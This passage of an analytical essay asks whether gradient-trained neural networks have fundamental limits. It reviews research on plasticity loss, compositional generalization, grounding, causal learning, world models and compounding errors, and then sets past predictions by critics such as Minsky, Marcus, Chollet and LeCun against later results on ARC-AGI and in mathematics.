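All these experiments used networks far smaller than a modern language model. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each round of eight, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Every model got worse at this eventually, but the larger ones took longer to start declining. The decline began after roughly

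T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights. For a billion weights this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion weights about 9 trillion tokens.

Since the exponent is below 1, multiplying the weights by ten multiplies the delay by only about 6.7. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone won't solve the problem. They also found the decline in three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt switching can't be the whole explanation. But the formula predicts when learning starts to slow, not when it stops, and the early losses were small. A common rule for compute-efficient training is 20 tokens per weight, and the formula puts the start of the decline for a billion-weight model at 1,800 tokens per weight.

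Nobody yet knows what causes this decline in language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units, growing weights and malfunctioning attention, but none of these matched the decline in every model. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero at each training step, may be a simple partial remedy. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights using different strengths of weight decay. Using more than usual made the models better at learning later tasks, sometimes even when it made them slightly worse at predicting text before those tasks.

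Even if no remedy worked at full scale, people could still retrain the model from scratch, and a model can learn a good deal from notes in its context without changing its weights. Loss of plasticity therefore makes lifelong learning require more computation. It would be a barrier to AGI only if an AGI had to keep training the same weights indefinitely and all the remedies failed.

### Recombining familiar parts

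In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack a basic feature of thought. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because people use rules to combine the meanings of a sentence's parts, but a network might learn one sentence without the other.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) with SCAN, a miniature language of 20,910 commands. A network had to translate each command into a series of actions. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) gives the example "jump after walk left twice", which means turn left, walk, turn left, walk, jump.

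The results depended on which commands Lake and Baroni held back for the test. Recurrent networks were almost perfect when the test commands were chosen at random. They did very badly when the commands required longer series of actions than any in training, or combined familiar words with a verb the networks had seen only by itself. A child who knows "walk twice" and learns "jump" needs no examples of "jump twice". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review by Baroni, gives average accuracies of 100% on the random selection and 12.5% on the verb seen only by itself.

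*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) reports that the networks never came to represent the new verb as similar to the others. This is unsurprising, since "jump" always appeared alone, nothing in the training signal rewarded the networks for treating it like "walk", and their inductive bias didn't lead them to do so anyway. Convolutional networks, a design from image recognition, did better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, so they hadn't fully learned the rules either.

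Even a high score on SCAN would have been weak evidence that a network had a general ability to recombine parts. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the test so that networks had to turn actions back into commands, and found that models that did well in one direction didn't necessarily do well in the other.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with an ordinary transformer and a different series of tasks. Each task had its own made-up language, in which words stood for coloured circles or ways of arranging them, and the same words changed meaning from one task to the next. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "fep" that the previous circle appears three times. After seeing a few examples, the network had to work out that "wif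 fep" meant three green circles.

Because the meanings kept changing, memorising them did not help the network. To reduce its loss, it had to infer each word's meaning from the examples and combine the meanings correctly. After gradient descent trained it to do this, the network was right about 82% of the time on new languages, and people given the same kind of test were right about 81% of the time. Devitt says in New York University's announcement that both the network and the people did better than GPT-4. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni compares this skill to hearing the new verb "to tiktok" and immediately understanding "to tiktok twice".

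The network still failed on SCAN's longer commands and on some new kinds of sentence structure. But in 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already solved the longer commands another way, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave a language model 14 examples and had it break each command into shorter ones before translating it. The model scored over 99%, compared with 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

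Special training may not be necessary either. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt and colleagues (2025) found that plain networks learned to recombine the parts of artificial tasks as the networks and their training data grew, but only if the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. People often need far fewer examples, so the remaining question is mostly how much data the skill requires.

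### Meaning without the world

The experiments on SCAN suggest that a model can gain an ability from one training signal that it doesn't gain from another. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of text is enough to learn meaning from, because text contains only words. By meaning they meant the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

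Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies without having seen anything they talk about. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person asks for help fighting off a bear with some sticks, it has nothing useful to say. It has never seen a bear or a stick, and it couldn't learn from the conversations what could be done with them.

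The octopus has overheard only one pair of friends, whereas people have written at length about bears, sticks and what happened when someone used a stick against a bear. Bender and Koller could reply that more text only gives the octopus more words to relate to one another. A definition of meaning can't settle whether those relations are enough for competent advice, because that is partly an empirical question. Their argument also covers only training on text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from data that connect words to something else, such as pictures or the results of actions, and gradient descent can train systems on those data too.

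Gwern points out that text-only models contain a lot of visual knowledge. Blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. Training on robotics data has so far done little to improve performance on other tasks, while models trained on text have improved robots. This is evidence against the view that intelligence needs a body, although a blind person still has touch, movement and other people to respond to them.

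### Learning causes by watching

A related worry concerns causes. Suppose a switch and a lamp are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. Perhaps the switch controls the lamp, or perhaps a hidden timer sets both. Someone who only watches can't tell which, however long the record, because both explanations predict the same observations. Someone who flips the switch can soon find out, because the lamp will match it every time if the switch controls the lamp, but only half the time if the timer does.

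Elias Bareinboim, Judea Pearl and colleagues proved that, for almost every system of causes, observations alone don't determine what would happen if someone intervened. A network trained only to predict passive observations therefore can't reliably learn causes without further assumptions or information.

Written language contains such information because people report what they did as well as what they saw. A manual that says the lamp comes on when you press the switch describes an intervention. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert who tested simple systems and then used the results. Without further training, the network could test new systems itself and use causal links that had never appeared in its data. A network that learns by reinforcement intervenes every time it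 acts, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from learning causes.

### World models

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network trained to predict sequences learns only which items tend to follow which, or also forms an internal model of what they describe. The researchers trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. They then used a second, small network to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal numbers, with an error rate under 2%. When they altered those numbers to change a piece, the transformer began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to make predictions.

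Good predictions don't guarantee an accurate model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained impossible roads and nonexistent flyovers. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, making some detours necessary, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

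Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) showed in *General agents contain world models* why this shortcut can't work for every purpose. They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate model of its surroundings, because anyone could recover the model from its choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when pushed, and the agent must choose between two goals for its next 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so it picks the second when k is 50, picks the first when k is 90, and switches when k is about 70. Its choices therefore reveal the probability that the door opens. Similar questions about other actions recover the rest of the model.

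The theorem assumes an environment that has a finite number of states, is fully visible to the agent, and follows fixed rules. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need an accurate world model. Within these limits, sceptics could show that gradient descent can't produce general agents by proving that it can't produce accurate world models. But they can't argue that a network could pass every test of long-term competence and still have no model of the world. The Othello and taxi experiments suggest that the quality of a network's world model depends on what its training requires.

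### Data that nobody has recorded

A network that can learn from any suitable signal still needs someone to supply one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most valuable skills the data don't exist. Programmers leave their work itself on the internet because programs are text, but most other people leave only descriptions of their work and advice about it. Learning to run a company from such material would be like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He says that learning more efficiently from each example won't help if there are no relevant examples.

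Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. Developers would need to know what success looks like in a field their system hasn't yet mastered, and systems can learn to pass an imperfect test without acquiring the skill. He mentions that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept in a well-known programming benchmark. He adds that success in business and politics depends on what millions of people would choose, which they reveal only when offered something.

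The problem is real, but its importance depends on how far skills transfer. A new company president has also never practised being president, and manages by drawing on experience from other jobs. Reed thinks AI systems mostly become good at what they practise. He sees little evidence that reinforcement learning transfers widely, though he admits that his view of the available data is partly a guess. Researchers could test his view by training a system on many kinds of work, leaving out several entirely, and measuring whether wider practice improves its performance on those.

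He expects AI companies to get the missing data by putting their systems to work throughout the economy, and argues that superintelligence won't suddenly emerge from an isolated data centre. Data that nobody has recorded can still be collected, so his argument is about the cost and delay of getting it, and he doesn't claim that AGI is impossible.

The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes almost the opposite complaint, that text contains too much. A network that predicts every recorded chess game has to model bad players as well as good ones. The records fill several gigabytes, while the chess program Stockfish takes up only 3 or 4 megabytes. The post concludes that prediction wastes most of a network's capacity on patterns nobody cares about. A commenter replies that a model can also attempt problems and train on its successful solutions, and that a weaker model can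 often check an answer it couldn't have found. The post's author concedes that the post's argument isn't a proof. The argument also isn't an objection to gradient descent itself, since the post praises AlphaGo Zero, a gradient-trained program that learned Go from a reliable measure of success.

### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading critic of language models, has a mathematical argument against systems that write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

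(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An answer of a few hundred words would almost always be wrong, even though 99% of its tokens were fine.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to repair. An error rate of 1% means an average of five errors per 500-token answer, but if errors clustered so that one answer in 20 contained 100 and the rest contained none, 95% of the answers would be perfect. A model that detected and corrected 99% of its errors would also get 95% of the answers right, because e would fall to 0.0001.

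Some measurements do show the pattern LeCun described. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, examined how AI agents performed on software and research tasks that take people from seconds to hours. The agents' success rate fell roughly exponentially with task length, as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. An agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning that it completes half of all one-hour tasks, would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes. People's success rate seemed to fall more slowly, perhaps because they correct more of their mistakes. But newer agents had longer half-lives, and the formula does not determine how small e can become.

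Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge. Models became less accurate as they went on, partly because earlier mistakes in their context made further mistakes more likely. Because the errors were not independent, accuracy was lower than the formula predicts. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but models trained to reason before answering didn't have the problem. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

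When errors really are independent, voting removes most of them. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, the majority of three attempts is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%:

| Attempts per step | Chance of completing 500 steps without error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. They used 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The model chose one move at a time, seeing only the current state. For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead, discarding any whose length or format suggested confusion. It made every move correctly.

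The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, the kind of help Roitblat complains about. Voting would also fail wherever most attempts made the same mistake, as with the chess-playing imitators. But the experiment refutes the idea that a system built from an unreliable language model must fail once a task is long enough. To establish that LeCun's formula sets a real limit, a sceptic would have to show that errors on some essential kind of task can't be made rare, detected or outvoted.

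### What a failed experiment can rule out

Lake and Baroni's first experiments showed that certain recurrent networks, trained on certain commands, didn't learn to recombine them. The experiments couldn't rule out that another network would, and one trained later did. A failure is stronger evidence of a limit when it persists as researchers vary the network and the training signal, and strongest when someone can explain why no variation would help. Joudaki and colleagues have such an explanation for frozen units, but it no longer applies once something unfreezes them.

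Successes also have limits as evidence. Separate networks have inferred the meanings of made-up words, tracked an Othello board and solved a long puzzle, but that doesn't show that one system could do all three, let alone do a job. To test for general ability, researchers need tasks that nobody prepared the system for. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* suggests newly invented games at least as complex as chess, and predicts that models trained by prediction will barely improve at them from one generation to the next. Substantial improvement would refute the post's claim about those models. If they did barely improve, researchers would still have to try the same games on networks trained in other ways.

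## Stated limits compared with what trained systems later did

Before anyone had a good way to train a network with several layers, critics were already naming things that neural networks would never do. Some of these claims came with a date or a test, so we can compare them with what later systems did. By late 2026, trained systems had done much of what critics thought impossible in reasoning and mathematics, but several claims about robots, data and reliability still stood.

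### *Perceptrons*

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest trainable network. A perceptron has only one layer of adjustable weights. It multiplies its inputs by these weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold.

If its inputs are two switches, such a network can't compute whether exactly one of them is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. With both switches off, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t can't be negative. With one switch on, the answer should be yes, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative. But with both switches on, the answer should be no, so the sum must not exceed t, and no weights can meet all these conditions.

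Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, which still hold. Their perceptron adds up the outputs of fixed detectors, each of which can compute any function of a limited number of points in an image. It can compute whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image. Computing whether a shape is in one piece requires detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows.

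A second layer solves the switch problem. One hidden unit turns on if at least one switch is on, another turns on if both are, and the output is yes when only the first unit is on. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could represent more, but they wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to explain or reject that judgment.

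In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers, and these networks learned the switch problem and small parity problems. Minsky and Papert replied in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons* that success on toy problems didn't show that the method would work on large ones. The doubt was reasonable then, but today's image recognisers, chess networks and language models all have many layers trained by gradient descent.

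The theorems covered one kind of network, and the guess extended their negative conclusions to networks they didn't cover. Minsky's intuition could also be too optimistic. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s Minsky predicted that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

### Marcus's concerns and his bet

In January 2018, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, including that networks needed too much data, had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, struggled with open-ended inference and gave answers people couldn't fully trust. He concluded that AGI would need other techniques alongside deep learning.

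Marcus supported his point about structure with Lake and Baroni's first experiments on SCAN, in which networks failed to recombine familiar words. Lake and Baroni later trained an ordinary transformer to match people on a similar test, which weakens that evidence. His concerns about data and trust have held up better.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. If the title meant that progress would soon stop, it was wrong. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated it at no less than 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

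METR says its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and in March 2026 it corrected recent estimates downward by up to 20%. A model that fails half the time is also far from dependable, so Marcus could say that reliability was the wall he meant.

Later in 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 and named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. If it managed at least three, Marcus would lose. They were:

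- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The claim about proofs now looks the weakest. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and found every step valid.

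Marcus could still win. The formalisation doesn't strictly settle the claim about proofs, because he specified arbitrary proofs from the literature, and Alpöge and Claude formalised their own argument. It doesn't settle the claim about programs either. The proof is an enormous piece of code, but Lean automatically rejects any faulty step, and most software has no such checker. The claims about films and novels depend on how strictly one reads "accurately" and "reliably", and no robot is close to cooking in an arbitrary kitchen.

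### New mathematics

In March 2025, Carlini asked sceptics to name a limit on language models in advance, and suggested a few himself. The last was that language models can't produce new knowledge. He thought this was the only one models might never pass, but he found it hard to state precisely because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI claimed results on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a lucky search might find.

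Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. But four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even a valid proof might not solve the original problem. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Only ten proofs came with the prompts used, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received on the rest.

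The division of labour is clearer for the Riemann Hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection between distant areas. By that standard the proof is new knowledge, although a person helped produce it.

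VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such work, so Roitblat's point about framing problems still holds. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics provides an unusually good training signal because a computer can check a finished proof, while there is no comparable way to check a wedding plan.

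Scores on set problems have risen just as sharply. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

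### Chollet's argument from curve fitting

François Chollet has argued since 2017 that larger networks wouldn't cure the main weaknesses of deep learning. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data. Once engineers freeze its weights, he argues, the network works like a static database. It can retrieve and blend the procedures it stored in training but can't assemble a new one for an unfamiliar situation. In his view, scaling won't help because a larger network is still a fitted curve and has the same limit.

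The argument is weakest where it infers fixed abilities from frozen weights. A computer's processor is also fixed when it leaves the factory, yet it can run programs written later. The theorems on chain of thought show that a transformer with fixed weights can likewise carry out new procedures if it writes down its steps and reads them back.

Later results also count against some of the book's narrower claims. Chollet says that without running code, even the best language models get only about 70% of additions right, because a network can't encode the exact procedure. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 kept a running total for more than 1,000 steps.

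In 2019 Chollet also released a test of his own argument, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The change might be filling in every enclosed area, or removing all but the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none needs language or schooling, so memorised facts should be little help. Chollet says a typical reader would score above 95%.

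Between 2019 and early 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, but the scores of base models, which have no extra training in reasoning, rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet wrote that no earlier AI model had shown signs of genuine fluid intelligence, his term for the ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

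He attributes the change to test-time adaptation, in which a system searches or learns while it works on the problem. His forecast that size alone wouldn't be enough had held up for five years. But he had called the weaknesses "inherent to curve fitting", and o3 is still a network whose weights come from gradient descent. Its training taught it to use a chain of thought well.

Chollet had reservations about o3 because it had used an enormous amount of computing power and still failed puzzles that people found very easy. He therefore helped build a harder version of the test.

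### ARC-AGI-2

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the original format, but its puzzles were harder to solve by brute force and better at distinguishing levels of ability. The best verified score in May 2025 was 3.0%.

By December ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, reached 54% at $30 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq later scored 75% on the public puzzles with another model, for under $8 each. In July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions at negligible cost per puzzle, which removes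 most of the objection to o3's cost.

ARC Prize also runs a competition for open-source systems that must work offline. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the entry relied heavily on synthetic data and on further training during the test. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms the figure.

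These results refute the idea that gradient-trained systems can't solve unfamiliar grid puzzles. They are weaker evidence about whether such systems learn efficiently, because once a puzzle format is public, developers can generate as many similar puzzles as they like for training. People don't need to practise on large numbers of artificial puzzles first.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is close to the test on newly invented games that the forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* proposed, although its games are simpler than those proposed. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out what counts as success, and plan.

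According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 games. The score depends on efficiency. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A score of 7.8% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 7.8% of the games. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human player would get the same score.

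The best results on ARC Prize's standard setup rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March figure is a later revision. ARC Prize first reported a different model in the lead, with 0.37%. The December figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article in a small technology outlet.

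In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. A network that could only retrieve stored answers shouldn't be able to do this unless its training had covered very similar games.

Some evidence supports that explanation of the earlier jump to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 when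 a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on one genre of game, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra got the lower score with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's internal reasoning from one move to the next and compressed long histories.

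| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, so Astra's 99.9% isn't comparable with other models' standard scores. Astra's two headline figures also come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. At maximum effort, the non-standard harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%.

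The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The adapter contains no information about the games, and the same trained weights choose every move. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing companies, but 98.6% may be better evidence of what a gradient-trained network can do with a working memory.

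OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar point in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression of old context. The tripling fits the 13.3% that the model scored on the public games. Reports often compare the 38.3% with its official 7.8% instead, which implies a nearly fivefold rise and probably overstates the effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer as fair, but not harnesses made for the benchmark.

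That distinction matters because people can put their own solutions into a harness. Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had built by hand, scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026) used a more general design, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. They reported 99% with older models and unchanged weights. But they tested only on public games, and they reran the games with low scores using a stronger model and kept the better score. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result.

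By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas, not just apply known ones.

### AI doing AI research

Whether AI can invent better AI is a natural test of the critics' claim that people still do the essential work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both companies were assessing their own products.

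Agents did worse in a small independent test. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the results suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at knowing which experiments would answer a question.

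Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in over half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A success rate that includes the tasks in which people intervened overstates what the agents can do by themselves.

### Driving lessons

Two days after the announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis, Yann LeCun mocked the claim that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his complaint that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

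One reply was that the teenager has already had 17 years of training. That's true, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as many. Another reply was that driverless taxis already carry passengers, which weakens the example but doesn't answer the point about data.

Neural networks seem to learn very differently during training than they do afterwards. In ARC-AGI-3, a trained model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than a typical person, without any change to its weights. But training those weights took vast amounts of data, and a person needs far less experience before new things become easy to learn. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that these systems can't learn from a few examples, but it does support Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs too much data.

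Even a perfect benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model works reliably. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 while users were reporting faults in it.

### Networks with added parts

Most of the systems behind these results combine a trained network with software that lets them search through possible answers, run programs, store notes or check proofs. A high score therefore can't show how much of the result came from gradient descent and how much from the added software.

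In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and instead looks for short rules to explain each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, at $0.000035 each. Combining it with the winning neural system from 2025 gave 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, more than either scored alone. Case and Danger take this as support for hybrid systems, which Marcus has long recommended.

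If tools count as other techniques, Marcus was right that developers would supplement deep learning, but he hasn't shown that they had to. Whether a supplemented system still counts as a product of gradient descent depends on which part does the general reasoning. A proof checker can reject bad steps but not suggest good ones, and an interpreter only runs the program the network writes. If engineers had to write a new solver for every kind of problem, they would deserve the credit. Researchers can measure each addition's contribution by removing it while keeping the weights fixed, as ARC Prize in effect does when it tests one model with two harnesses.

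### Why the next prediction might hold

These failed predictions don't show that the next one will fail too. Suppose we could rank 100 abilities by how hard they are for gradient-trained networks to learn. One hypothesis is that training can reach all 100, and another is that it can reach only the first 89. Networks can learn the first 89 under either hypothesis, so seeing them learn 70 of those doesn't favour either. It only rules out a barrier among those 70.

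The choice of tests also exaggerates the record of success. Developers prefer benchmarks that their next few models might improve on, because a test that every system fails for a decade doesn't help them compare designs. People are also more likely to remember a confident prediction that failed than a dull one that held, such as the prediction that household robots would take a long time.

The record is much stronger evidence against particular reasons for expecting a limit. If fitting a curve to data made it impossible to handle novelty, scores on ARC-AGI-3 should have stayed near zero however much developers trained their models. Anyone who proposes a new limit for the same reason has to explain why that reason didn't hold before.

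## What surveyed researchers and leading critics deny

Many AI researchers doubt that larger versions of today's systems will ever amount to AGI, and some of the best known have left large companies to try other approaches. Their doubts deserve attention because they know these systems well. But most of them don't deny that gradient descent could produce AGI, and most of the systems they propose would still learn by it.

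### What the surveys asked

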